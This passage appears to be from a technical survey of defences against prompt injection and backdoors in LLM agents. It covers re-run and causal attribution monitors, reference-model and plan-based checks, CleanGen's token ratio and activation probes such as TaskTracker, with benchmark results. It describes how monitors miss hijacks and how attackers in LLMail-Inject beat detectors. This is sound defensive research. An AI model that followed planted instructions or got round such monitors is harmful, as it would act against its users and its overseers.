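AgentSentry did best by a wide margin, but its own developers ran the comparison. None of the 949 attacks on each agent succeeded, which is consistent with a true success rate of up to 0.39%. CausalArmor did much worse than in its own developers' tests. Differences in agents, attacks and setup may explain part of the gap. Its frequent false alarms did less harm than the table suggests, because it only rewrites text. With GPT-4o, it disturbed 58% of clean tasks, but completion fell only from 78% to 71%.

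All these tests used fixed attack texts, so they don't measure how well the methods resist attackers who adapt.

### When the user tells the agent to follow a document

Users sometimes want untrusted text to decide what the agent does, but the causal approach assumes it shouldn't. If the request is "please pay this bill", the bill supplies the amount and the account, and the agent may pay it even when the request is masked.

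MELON raised false alarms on nine of AgentDojo's 97 clean tasks with GPT-4o, and all nine were requests of this kind. Some asked the agent to pay a bill from a file, and others to complete everything on a to-do list. Zhu and colleagues argue that these alarms expose real risks, because the agent would follow instructions that nobody had checked. That is reasonable as a security policy, but the user did ask the agent to pay the bill. Task Shield would probably make the opposite mistake and accept a false invoice on the list.

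Full delegation is outside AttriGuard's scope, and He and colleagues removed 62 of 944 attack cases from their tests because they involved full delegation or needed only text. AttriGuard does cover partial delegation. If a user says to email Alice when a web page is in English and Bob otherwise, the page may determine which of the two gets the email. An email to Carol would require influence that the user never granted.

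A single document can contain both kinds of instruction. In one CausalArmor case, the user told the agent to follow a landlord's notice, which announced a rent increase and also contained a planted payment instruction. CausalArmor removed the planted part, and the agent then updated the rent. The score alone couldn't have separated the two instructions, because it is computed over the whole file as one passage. The rewriting model separated them according to whether they served the request, much as an intent check does.

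### When the action needs both sources

Even a fully specified task can depend on untrusted text. *ARGUS* (2026) calls a task context-dependent if the correct next action depends on what the agent reads while it works. Suppose a user asks for a payment to Alice, and the agent looks up Alice's account number. The payment depends on both the request, which gives the reason to pay, and the lookup, which supplies the account number.

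CausalArmor's comparison can flag this payment. Removing the request might lower the payment's log-probability by 5.0, while removing the lookup might lower it by 20, because a model can't guess a long account number and every wrong digit lowers the probability further. The lookup therefore matters more than the request, although the user chose both the payment and the recipient.

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, measured this effect with a reconstruction of CausalArmor's score. They built 24 cases in which the authorised action stayed the same, but a value it needed came either from the user or from a legitimate tool. Moving the value from the user to the tool made the action look more like an attack in all 24 cases, with both scoring models. At τ = 0, this harmless change turned an "allow" into a "flag" in 20 cases with one scoring model and 18 with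 the other.

The researchers also compared the authorised action with an unauthorised version, such as a payment to Mallory instead of Alice. The unauthorised version scored worse by about 0.5 points on average, but moving the value had shifted the score by 1.0 to 1.2 points. When they set the threshold so that no authorised actions were flagged, only 25.0% of unauthorised actions were flagged with one model and 37.5% with the other.

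The 24 cases are artificial, but the same pattern appeared in a small sample of ordinary benchmark tasks. The request had the most influence on 75.0% of actions when the user supplied the needed value and on 16.7% when the agent had to find it. This may partly explain why CausalArmor disturbed so many clean tasks in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

MELON should handle the payment to Alice better. It tests whether the tool output alone is enough to produce the action, and an account number without a request gives the model no reason to pay anyone. AgentSentry should also allow the payment, because it removes instructions from the tool output and keeps the facts. Neither method checks that the account number is correct, so both can miss an altered value in a call that the task requires.

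AttriGuard tries to weaken the instructions in a tool's output while keeping the facts. A model rewrites the output as plain description, changes commands into reports of what the text claims, and tones down reasons for acting. The agent's model then repeats the current step with the rewritten output. The original tool call goes ahead if the replay contains the same call, or if a judge decides that a slightly different one still fits the request. The agent keeps working from the original text, so the rewriting can't damage details such as names and amounts.

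He and colleagues report that no fixed attack succeeded against AttriGuard on AgentDojo, and that it used about twice the usual number of tokens. Ahad and colleagues found that on their matched cases it blocked 47.1% of authorised calls and 36.3% of unauthorised ones, a difference that could be chance. The judge was stricter with unauthorised calls, but more of those calls appeared unchanged in the replay and never reached the judge.

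AttriGuard did better when the agent could continue after a block. On 14 benchmark tasks with conflicting planted text, the unauthorised outcome fell from 17 of 70 runs to two of 70. The agent usually went on to do what the user wanted after AttriGuard blocked an unauthorised call, but it did not do so in any of the nine runs where AttriGuard blocked an authorised one.

### When the second run goes its own way

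Two runs can differ for reasons unrelated to an attack. A model may look up a contact before checking the calendar in one run and after checking it in the other. If the second run continues freely, such differences build up until the runs are no longer comparable.

MELON avoids some of this by giving the masked run the normal run's tool outputs and caching the masked run's earlier calls. The runs can still diverge. In 15% of the missed attacks that Zhu and colleagues examined, the normal run used information already in its context, while the masked run called a tool to fetch it again. In another 12%, the normal run invented the information or called a tool that didn't exist, so the calls didn't match.

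AttriGuard replays one step at a time. It copies the agent's real actions into the history, replaces only the tool outputs, and prompts the model for the next action, so earlier differences can't accumulate. The agent might still make three independent calls in one step while the replay makes only one and leaves the others for later, and AttriGuard would then block the other two. It reduces this problem by telling the model to make all independent calls together.

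AgentSentry's replays also cover only one step. CausalArmor avoids divergence altogether because it scores a fixed action instead of generating a second one. However, it relies on the stand-in model responding to the missing text as the agent's own model would.

ActGuard uses a related comparison to trace an unexpected tool call. Wang and colleagues look for passages that support the chosen tool more than they support the most plausible expected tool. They merge near-identical passages first, which should help when two emails hide each other's influence.

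### When the cause lies many steps back

In a long session, the agent may read planted text early and act on it much later. By then, its own notes may repeat the instruction, so removing the planted text would change little. CausalArmor addresses this by blanking out the agent's later reasoning, but only after it has flagged a passage. It also adds a version of the context to its batch for each tool output, so long sessions take more computation to check.

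Zhang and colleagues tested this with 96 attacked sessions of 3 to 24 documents or other items. In some, the planted text took effect only later, and in others it passed through the agent's memory or came in several parts. The attacker succeeded in 11 sessions with AgentSentry (11.5%), 32 with MELON, 37 with CausalArmor and 71 with AttriGuard. However, MELON completed none of the users' tasks because it held back the messages they had asked for. AgentSentry intervened in nine of 96 matching clean sessions, and its protection weakened as the sessions grew longer.

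The type of goal mattered too. In 48 of the attacked sessions, or half, the goal was to make the agent send the right message to the right person but include private material collected in earlier, unnecessary steps. The final call looked legitimate, so checking it alone revealed little. AgentSentry let seven of these attacks succeed. When the researchers switched off the score that tracks changes over several steps, 43 succeeded.

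## Comparing the output with a reference model or a plan made beforehand

A re-run compares a model with itself, so it can't reveal a fault introduced in training. Other monitors compare the output with a reference from outside the run: a second model's output on the same input, a plan that a model makes from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text, or the token probabilities of a supposedly clean model.

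| Standard | What counts as a deviation | What the comparison assumes |
|---|---|---|
| A second model with the same input | The two models give different answers or propose different actions | The attack does not push both models to the same result |
| A plan made beforehand | The agent makes a call that is not in the plan | The request alone settles which steps the task needs |
| A clean model's token probabilities | The agent's model strongly favours a token that is unlikely under the clean model | The clean model does not share the backdoor and is about as capable |

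### Why agreement between two models proves little

If a stranger's email makes a mail assistant forward the inbox, a monitor can detect the hijack by comparing the assistant's output with that of a second model that only writes a summary. But the second model reads the same email, and if it also proposes forwarding the inbox, the monitor raises no alarm.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two models make the same error. To apply it to hijacks, let p₁ be the chance that a planted text hijacks the agent, and p₂ the chance that it makes the reference model take the same action. Then

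P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)),

where ρ is the correlation between the two errors. If the errors are independent, ρ is 0 and only p₁p₂ remains.

In the researchers' example, one model errs 10% of the time and the other 5%. Both err together 0.5% of the time if their errors are independent, and 5% of the time if the better model errs only when the other does. Suppose the agent is the model with the 10% error rate and the reference is the other. The reference model would miss one hijack in 20 if the errors were independent, about a quarter if their correlation were 0.3, and half in the worst case.

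Even the ordinary mistakes of language models are strongly correlated. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. This correlation limits the benefit of adding more models. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine judge models carried as much information as 2.18 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

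Planted text can hijack a reference model as well as the model it is meant to check. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) replayed attack texts that had succeeded in LLMail-Inject, a public challenge to hijack an email assistant. In 1,537 replays, the attacks succeeded 105 times against gpt-oss-20b and 117 times against Qwen3-30B, an unrelated model. If the successes were independent, about eight attacks would have worked on both models, but 62 did, a correlation of about 0.53. As a reference model for gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B would have exposed 41% of the hijacks, instead of the 92% expected if the successes were independent.

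At least 90% of the successful attacks on each model used one broad type of text, so the overlap probably reflects a shared weakness. The language models that Yao and colleagues tested on news articles agreed even more closely.

### What would make a second model's errors independent

Choosing a reference model from another developer may do little to reduce shared errors. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open models from five families. They used probes on each model's activations to judge whether claims were true, and counted the false claims that were judged true for both models in a pair. With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims judged true for both fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%.

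By the formula, correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, and the product of the two models' error rates accounted for the rest. Individual pairs of models shared from 0.5% to 29% of possible errors, so an operator learns more by testing a particular pair than by checking who developed each model.

The researchers also found a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They asked both models whether a claim and its opposite were true. If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. But this check can't catch two models that consistently accept the false statement and reject the true one, as two agents following the same planted text usually would.

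That study involved no attacks. Under attack, how independent two models are depends on the attack method. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* covers strings that an optimisation program tunes to one model. Strings tuned on Qwen3-4B succeeded 61.3% of the time on that model, 24.7% on the larger Qwen3-32B, and less than 2% on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A reference model from another family would therefore expose most of these hijacks, but it is less useful against readable attacks, which transfer more easily between models.

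A reference model is more useful if it resists injection than if it merely differs from the agent's model. When Dziemian and colleagues re-ran successful attacks from their competition on every model, 53% worked on Qwen3 VL 235B and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Attacks that beat Opus often worked on Qwen too, but not the reverse. Opus would therefore have been an excellent check on a Qwen agent, but Qwen would have been a poor check on an Opus agent. Some of this transfer may have come from participants adapting attacks that had worked on one model for use on another.

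A backdoor is less likely than planted text to affect the reference model too, because a trigger that an attacker has trained into one model should have no special effect on a model from an unrelated source. With planted text, the surest way to keep the attacker from influencing the standard that the output is compared with is to set that standard before any model reads the text.

### Choosing the tools in advance

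*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formalizes an arrangement in which a trusted planner sees only the user's request and specifies the tool calls and outputs the task requires. The agent then reads untrusted content, and a runtime monitor compares the agent's calls with the plan. *PlanGuard* (2026) uses such an isolated planner and points out that planted text can't influence a reference set made without it. This guarantee covers the plan but not PlanGuard's second stage, which decides whether a deviation is harmless.

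The simplest version is AgentDojo's tool filter. As *AgentArmor* (2025) describes it, before the run starts, a model lists the tools the user's task needs, and the filter removes the rest. Debenedetti and colleagues count 24 tools in AgentDojo's office environment. To summarise unread mail, the assistant needs the tool that reads messages and perhaps one or two more. Without the tools for sending and forwarding, a hijacked assistant can't pass the inbox to a stranger.

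*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested the filter with GPT-4o-mini. The filter cut attack success from 30.7% to 7.6% and raised the share of user tasks completed under attack from 48.3% to 50.4%. The agent also used 40% fewer tokens because it no longer had to read the descriptions of dozens of tools. *PromptArmor* (2025) reports 0.79% attack success for the same filter, but only 18.8% of user tasks completed under attack. Removing more tools would lower both figures, though the tests may have differed in other ways.

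A list of tools is a coarse plan. If the user asks the assistant to reply to a colleague, the tool for sending messages has to stay on the list, and the attacker can use it too.

### DRIFT's sequence and checklist

Li and colleagues' defence, DRIFT, also specifies the order of the calls and what goes into them. Before the agent reads anything, a planning model splits the request into subtasks. It then writes the shortest sequence of tool calls that would complete the task, along with a JSON checklist of the arguments each call needs and where their values should come from.

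The checklist covers cases where the attacker needs the same tool as the user. Suppose a user asks for a flight from Paris to London, and an attacker plants text requesting one from London to New York. Both bookings use the same tool at the same point in the sequence, but only the user's matches the cities on the checklist.

If a value is unknown at the start, the checklist can specify where it must come from. For example, if the user asks for a payment to Alice, the checklist can require that the account number come from the contact lookup. This check confirms the number's source but not that the number is correct, so a checklist protects less against task tampering when the altered value comes from the expected source.

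Each time the agent proposes a call, a second component, the validator, compares it with the sequence and the checklist. A call that matches both goes ahead. If the call departs from the sequence, the validator sorts it into one of three classes:

- Read: the call only retrieves information, such as opening an inbox. The validator approves it.
- Write: the call creates, changes or deletes data. A model judges whether it fits the user's intent.
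- Execute: the call affects a third party, for example by sending an email. A model judges this too.

If the model approves a write or execute call, DRIFT adds the call to the plan. Otherwise the agent asks the user, which the researchers counted as a refusal in their tests.

In the mail example, the plan for the summary contains one call, to read the unread messages. If an email says that the deadlines are in a shared spreadsheet, the agent can open the spreadsheet because that is a read call. Forwarding the inbox is an execute call, so the validator compares it with the request for a summary and should reject it.

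Automatically approving reads keeps the agent useful, and a read does no direct harm. But a read can bring private material into the context, and a later message can then include it, as in many of the attacks Zhang and colleagues ran on long sessions.

The last component, the isolator, looks for instructions in tool outputs that conflict with the request and masks them before they enter the agent's memory. It is meant for attacks that involve no unplanned tool call and affect only the final answer, such as a planted hotel recommendation.

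The researchers added these parts one at a time, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent on AgentDojo:

| Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Fixed plan | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Plan and validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Plan, validator and isolator | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |
| Isolator alone | 61.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |

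The fixed plan stopped nearly all attacks, but the agent failed about a third of the tasks it could otherwise complete. The validator recovered most of those tasks by accepting some deviations from the plan, but this more than doubled the attack success rate. The final attack success rate of 1.4% therefore depends heavily on the isolator, which reads the untrusted text directly. The complete system used about 2.9 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent.

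### What a deviation means when the facts change the task

A plan can cover only the actions that can be predicted from the request. If the user writes "if the contract is due this week, tell my lawyer", the plan can include a conditional email to the lawyer. But if the request is "deal with anything urgent", the necessary tool calls can't be listed in advance, so an unplanned call may result from an attack, new information or a poor plan.

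The longer a task is, the more likely it is that new information will make the original plan outdated. Li and colleagues found that fixed plans and DRIFT's adjustable plans performed similarly on AgentDojo tasks of one or two steps. On tasks of three or more steps, the success rate fell sharply with fixed plans but held steady with adjustable ones.

AgentDojo probably understates the problem. According to *Trident* (2026), only 20 of its 97 user tasks depend on data that the agent reads along the way, so a defence can do well on the benchmark without ever changing its plan. In *Trident*'s own benchmark, ReplanInject, 43 of 45 tasks leave part of the plan to untrusted content, and the injection sits in that same content. In 22 tasks, the request specifies the action and the content determines a condition or a choice, such as whether a venue is confirmed. In another 18, the content determines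 which actions to take and how many.

Every defence that Li and colleagues tried performed poorly on AgentDyn, an earlier benchmark of open-ended tasks. CaMeL, which uses the request to fix all steps and data flows in advance, let no attacks succeed on AgentDojo but completed none of the users' tasks on AgentDyn. DRIFT balanced security and usefulness best on AgentDyn, though the researchers still describe a large gap between current defences and practical needs.

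*APEX* (2026) describes a trade-off for monitors with a fixed plan. Such a monitor can refuse a legitimate deviation and leave the task unfinished, or judge the deviation against context that the attacker has helped to shape. DRIFT reduces the second risk by judging only riskier calls and cleaning the context first. But if the validator has to read a new fact to see why a call is necessary, it faces the same difficulty as any other intent check.

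A plan can also look only one step ahead, like ActGuard's list of plausible next tools. Wang and colleagues use the list as a local point of comparison, not a whitelist. They predict tool names but not arguments, because the arguments depend on what the current step returns. Predicting one step at a time takes new facts into account but loses the protection of a plan made in advance. An unexpected tool still stands out if planted text takes effect immediately, because the prediction was made before the agent read the text. If the text takes effect a step later, the agent has already read it when it makes the prediction, and the attacker's tool may be on the list.

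### CleanGen's probability ratio

A plan of tool calls is little help when a backdoored model changes the wording of an answer. CleanGen, which Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *CLEANGEN*, designed for this case, compares two models one token at a time. The target model may contain a backdoor, and the reference model is supposed to be free of it. For each token xₜ, CleanGen computes a suspicion score,

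sₜ = P(xₜ | earlier tokens) / P_ref(xₜ | earlier tokens),

where P is the probability under the target model and P_ref the probability under the reference model. The procedure is as follows:

1. The target model proposes the next four tokens.
2. The reference model computes its own probability for each of them in a single pass.
3. CleanGen checks the scores in order and keeps each token that scores below a threshold, which the researchers set at 20.
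4. At the first token that reaches the threshold, it discards that token and the rest of the batch. The reference model supplies a replacement, and the target model continues from there.

Suppose a trigger makes the target model insert a brand name with probability 0.9, while the reference model assigns it 0.01. The score is 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, so CleanGen replaces the token. If the reference model had assigned it 0.3, the score would be 3 and the token would stay. Because no probability exceeds 1, CleanGen can replace a token only if the reference model assigns it a probability of 0.05 or less.

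The 2024 tests used models with about 7 billion parameters, which are small and old by current standards. The backdoors made the models mention a brand, write negatively about a politician, insert a line into code or answer harmful questions. Five attacks succeeded on 20% to 77% of prompts without a defence and on 0% to 3% with CleanGen. Thresholds from 5 to 50 gave similar results. Generating a token took 1.3 times as long on average with CleanGen.

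CleanGen repairs text and does not classify runs, and counting the tokens it replaces would be an unreliable way to detect an attack. It replaced fewer than 5% of tokens on clean prompts and usually more when a trigger was present. But in the attack that inserted a line of code, it replaced a smaller share on triggered prompts than on clean ones, because the attacker's line was a tiny part of the output.

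The researchers also tested reference models with backdoors of their own, using each of three backdoored models as the reference for the other two. Attack success stayed between 0% and 5% in all six pairings. The reference model therefore doesn't have to be clean, but it must not share the target's backdoor. If both models gave the planted brand name a probability of 0.9, the score would be 1 and the name would stay in the output. Two models trained on the same poisoned data could fail this way.

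### Probability signals in multi-step agents

*BackdoorAgent* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tried the same kind of comparison on agents that answered questions, wrote code, used websites and made driving decisions. It compared the probabilities of the agent's output tokens in clean and attacked runs. Even when the attack controlled the agent, tokens that served the attacker's goal had only slightly higher probabilities on average than other tokens, and the difference varied between tasks. A detector based on a reference model had an AUROC only modestly above 0.5, the level expected from guessing.

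The researchers suggest that an agent's many steps dilute the signal. An attack may take effect several steps after the trigger appears, and in the meantime the agent produces ordinary reasoning and reads search results and tool outputs. A wrong purchase may involve only a few tokens in a long trace.

The location of the trigger may matter as much. The benchmark uses "backdoor" broadly and places most triggers in the agent's plans, memory or tool outputs instead of the model's weights. A reference model given the same context also receives the poisoned material, so its probability for the attacker's token can rise along with the target model's, keeping the ratio low. The test is good evidence that CleanGen's signal does not work against these attacks, but weaker evidence about an agent with a backdoor in its weights and a reference model with clean weights.

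### The cost of a weaker reference model

A reference model may also disagree with the agent because it is worse at the task. Suppose the agent answers 95% of clean questions correctly and the reference model 80%. However their errors overlap, the agent is right and the reference model wrong on at least 15% of the questions, so a monitor that flags every disagreement has a false-positive rate of at least 15%. If the errors are independent, the monitor catches more hijacks, but its false-positive rate rises to at least 23%.

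Kim and colleagues observed the same effect when they used one model's answers to grade others. Each grader underrated models more accurate than itself because it marked their correct answers wrong wherever its own were wrong. It overrated less accurate models because it accepted errors it shared with them.

Token ratios have the same problem. Suppose the next token is the correct result of a hard calculation, and the agent's model gives it a probability of 0.9 while a weaker reference model gives it 0.01. Its score is 90, the same as the planted brand name's, so no threshold can separate the two, and CleanGen would replace the correct token with the weaker model's prediction.

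In the 2024 tests, these replacements barely changed scores on a standard helpfulness benchmark because the models in each pair had similar ability. When Li and colleagues based the reference model on the larger Llama-2-13B, helpfulness scores rose above those of the undefended models in all five setups. Some replacements had probably improved on weak choices that the hijacking had not affected. A small reference model would instead make a leading agent's output worse.

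A stronger reference model reduces these false alarms, but Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models also shared more of their mistakes. General ability doesn't guarantee resistance to planted text either. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran, models' scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with attack success, and the correlation was not statistically significant (r = −0.31). An operator has to measure both how often the two models disagree on clean tasks and how many attacks work on both.

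## Reading a change of task from internal activations

A monitor can examine activations as soon as the model has processed its input, whereas a monitor that compares outputs or tool calls has to wait until the model produces them.

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, often between 30 and 80. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for every token, typically several thousand, called the token's activation at that layer. An activation can reflect earlier tokens but not later ones, so only the last token's activation can reflect the whole context. The model also uses the last token's activation to compute the next token. If the mail assistant is about to forward the inbox instead of summarising it, the difference is likely to appear in that activation.

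Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore treat the last token's activation as a representation of the model's current task. In support, they cite Hendel and colleagues, who extracted a "task vector" from a model that had read a few worked examples. Applying that vector to a new query had the same effect as the examples.

### Subtracting the user's request

Their method, TaskTracker, compares the model's state before and after it reads untrusted text:

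1. The model reads the user's request, and TaskTracker records the last token's activation at a chosen layer.
2. The model reads the request followed by the untrusted text, and TaskTracker records the activation of the new last token.
3. TaskTracker subtracts the first activation from the second. The result is the activation delta.
4. A classifier uses the delta to decide whether the text added a task.

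With h for the last token's activation, the delta is

Δ = h(request + untrusted text) − h(request).

The subtraction matters because different requests, such as translating and summarising, produce different activations even when nobody is attacking. Subtracting the activation for the request alone leaves mostly the effect of the added text.

The simpler classifier is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in Δ by a learned weight, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

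P(injected task) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · Δ + b))).

The alternative is metric learning. A small network E turns each activation into a point, and training tries to reduce

|E(request) − E(clean)|² − |E(request) − E(injected)|² + 0.3.

This pulls the point for a request towards the point for the same request with clean text and pushes it away from points for inputs with an injected task. In use, TaskTracker raises an alarm if the points from steps 1 and 2 are too far apart.

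In most tests, both inputs also included a prompt for the model to list the requests it was about to carry out. TaskTracker reads the activation before the model writes the list. When models did write the list, their answers were often generic and sometimes included invented tasks, so the text did not reliably show what the model had registered.

### Results on unfamiliar injections

The training data contained 418,110 clean examples and the same number with an injected task. Each example paired a Wikipedia paragraph with a question about it or a general task such as translation. The researchers injected harmless tasks, such as trivia questions and everyday instructions, at the beginning, middle or end of the paragraph.

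The 62,268 test examples used kinds of injection absent from training: coding tasks, harmful requests, and jailbreaks (prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training). The researchers trained separate probes for six open models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, from the Phi-3, Mistral, Mixtral and Llama-3 families. On every model, the linear probe's AUROC was between 0.994 and 0.999 at the best layer tried, but only 0.62 to 0.83 at the first layer.

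The probe did worse on a private set of about 13,000 harder examples, which included long documents, unusual encodings and subtly worded injections. Its AUROC was 0.934, compared with 0.959 for a commercial text classifier whose training data resembled the test set. Retraining the probe on the classifier's training data raised its AUROC to 0.989.

### Present, registered or obeyed

When an email contains an instruction, the model may not treat it as one, or may recognize it and ignore it. The model is hijacked only if it acts on the instruction. TaskTracker's training labels record only whether the researchers inserted an instruction, so they don't separate instructions the model would obey from those it would ignore.

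Even so, the probes respond to more than instruction-like wording. In one test, the clean and injected examples contained the same questions, but in the clean examples the questions were part of the prose instead of being addressed to the model. Probes at early layers did little better than guessing, while probes at later layers reached an AUROC of up to 0.997.

In another test, Mixtral 8x7B summarised old chatbot conversations, which are full of instructions that the model should not follow. With a plain request for a summary, the average distance between the two points was 1.15, compared with 0.55 for clean text and 1.57 for injected tasks. When the request included a firm instruction to ignore the instructions in the conversations, the distance fell to 0.54 for the same conversations.

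But the distance did not show whether a model obeyed the injected instruction. Abdelnabi and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the models' responses to the injected examples by whether the model had carried out the injected task, refused it or not reacted to it. Average distances were similar in all three groups. The researchers consider this useful because detecting drift is easier than predicting whether an attack will succeed. An operator can therefore treat a TaskTracker alarm as good evidence of a planted instruction, but only weak evidence that the model followed it.

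Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, measured this difference for several newer methods, but not for TaskTracker. They ran 2,000 attacks on each of two open models, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B, sorted them by whether the model obeyed, and compared each group with the same 1,000 clean prompts. The table gives the AUROC for four of the methods.

| Method | What it looks for | Qwen, obeyed | Qwen, not obeyed | Gemma, obeyed | Gemma, not obeyed |
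|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | Differences between clean and injected prompts | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.821 | 0.980 |
| J-lens | Activations linked to words about attacks | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| Role probe | Untrusted text that the model represents like system instructions | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
| Attention Tracker | Attention moving from the request to the untrusted text | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.887 | 0.636 |

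PIShield, a linear probe with labels much like TaskTracker's, was better at detecting attacks that failed. A blatant instruction may be easy for the probe to detect and easy for the model to reject. Attention Tracker, which measures how strongly the model draws on different parts of its input, was better at detecting attacks that worked. The failed and successful attacks also differed in wording and length, which may explain part of the pattern.

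A probe can learn to predict whether a model will follow an injected instruction if its training labels record whether the model did. In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) train one probe on attention patterns to detect an injected instruction and another to predict whether the model will follow it. To label examples for the second probe, they run the model on each attack and check its answer. BASIS rejects an input only if both probes flag it.

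On a sentiment task with Qwen3-8B, 322 of 500 attacks failed even with one of the weakest developer prompts, and all 500 failed with the two strongest. The first probe alone rejected all of these failed attacks. With both probes, BASIS rejected 0% to 12.4% of them, depending on the prompt, and at most 3.8% of all attacks both succeeded and got past it. In an agent, though, an ignored instruction could still take effect at a later step.

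### Human attackers in LLMail-Inject

TaskTracker's developers tried two injections designed to make the activations look normal, and the probes detected both. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a much harder test, a public challenge in which 839 participants made 461,640 attempts over two phases to get a simulated email assistant to send an unauthorised message. Participants knew which defence they faced and could read how it worked, and there was no penalty for failed attempts.

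After the challenge, the organisers ran each detector on all the emails that had made the assistant call its send tool (25,323 from the first phase and 3,688 from the second). In the table, the share of successful teams is for the most complex scenario, with GPT-4o-mini as the assistant. The number of attempts is an average over all first-phase scenarios and includes only teams that eventually succeeded. Ranges cover different versions of a detector.

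| Detector | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success | Recall, first phase | Recall, second phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 60–68% | 43–49% |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 76–95% | 90–99.8% |
| Language model as judge | 32% | 506 | 99.4% | 96.5% |

TaskTracker was harder to beat than the text classifier, but almost half of the teams that tried beat it, even though its AUROC on a fixed test set was above 0.99.

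Every email in the replay had triggered a tool call, so the recall figures come closer to measuring how many hijacks are detected than TaskTracker's original tests did. At the thresholds used, TaskTracker and the text classifier raised no false alarms on the synthetic clean emails, but they may do so on real inboxes, which may be messier.

On first-phase attacks, TaskTracker's recall was 76.1% with Phi-3, 88.1% with Phi-4 and 94.9% with Phi-3.5 MoE. Recall may have been higher with the newer models partly because the organisers introduced them for TaskTracker only in the second phase, so first-phase participants had no chance to adapt to them.

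Emails that avoided detection were also less likely to trigger the send tool. Across all the first-phase defences, 4% of them did so, compared with about 19% of detected emails. When the organisers combined every defence, 17% of teams succeeded in the scenario shown in the table.

### Probes on agents

TaskTracker assumes a single request followed by a block of data, whereas an agent reads many tool outputs one after another. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes for this setting in *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*. Their probes read the last activation before each of the agent's turns, without subtracting another activation from it. A turn counts as positive if the latest tool output contains an injection, whether or not the agent obeys it.

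The researchers tested eight open models, from Qwen3.5-2B to Kimi-K3 with 2.8 trillion parameters. On AgentDojo tasks with unfamiliar applications, attacks and system prompts, the AUROC was between 0.934 and 0.979. These figures are slightly optimistic because the researchers used the test results to pick the best layer. The results still extend the earlier finding to far larger models and longer runs.

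*Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* gives a reason to doubt such scores. Its experiments used seven simple numbers to predict which turns contained an injection. These numbers included the step number and the length of the latest tool output. The predictions reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 without any access to the model.

The paper also tested probes trained with Dong and colleagues' recipe on two kinds of harmless case. At the default threshold, the probes flagged a median of 80% of "clean twins" (the same moments in the same tasks, without the injection). They flagged 98% of harmless notices formatted like an attack. Adding such cases to the training data and using a slightly different classifier cut these rates to 17% and 11% in familiar applications. With a threshold set on normal traffic, the improved probe flagged 95% of the attacks that the agent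 obeyed.

TaskTracker avoids part of this problem because it compares two readings of the same conversation, so position in the conversation can't reveal the answer. An injection still makes the text longer, so Abdelnabi and colleagues included longer clean documents in their tests to check for an effect of length.

Dong and colleagues also found that an agent's activations can reveal an injection even when the agent obeys it. They examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had read an injection and the probe had detected it. According to Gupta and Tembey's account of the study, in 47.0% of these turns the model explicitly recognised the risk but took no defensive action.

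The probe could be used to prompt the agent instead of blocking it. Dong and colleagues insert a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning when their probe raises an alarm. On the hardest attacks for Qwen3-8B, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9%, and the model completed 69.1% of clean tasks. Inserting the warning at every turn stopped about as many attacks, but the model completed only 54.3% of clean tasks.

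### Probes in Anthropic's products

In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reports how much its probes on tool outputs helped against Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Shade had 200 attempts per scenario.

In coding tasks, the probes cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 7.03% to 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8 and from 0.56% to 0.18% for Opus 5, both with extended reasoning. For Claude Mythos 5, the rate barely changed, from 0.45% to 0.41%. The probes also helped less when the agent operated a screen. For Opus 4.8, the rate fell from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios in which at least one attack worked rose from seven to eight out of 14.

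### Access, retraining and long inputs

All these methods need access to a model's internals while it runs. *DriftNet* (2026) cites this requirement in support of its own monitor, which reads only the trace. Customers who use a closed model through an online service usually don't have that access.

Anyone who can't read a model's activations can run an open model on the same text and probe that one instead. The LLMail-Inject organisers used Phi models this way to check attacks on GPT-4o-mini. Dong and colleagues found that a probe on Qwen3-8B, reading other models' traces, did about as well as each model's own probe. This makes monitoring easier, but it suggests that the probes mainly detect planted text, since Qwen3-8B's activations can't directly reveal what a different model is about to do.

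Each model needs its own probe because activations differ between models. The most informative layer also varies, from layer 2 of 32 in Qwen3.5-9B to layer 38 of 78 in GLM-5.2. Collecting activations for TaskTracker's full dataset took 36 to 96 hours per model, though 5% of the training data was enough for an AUROC of 0.9986. Abdelnabi and colleagues did not test whether a probe keeps working after the model is trained further, and they suggest keeping a separate, stable model for detection.

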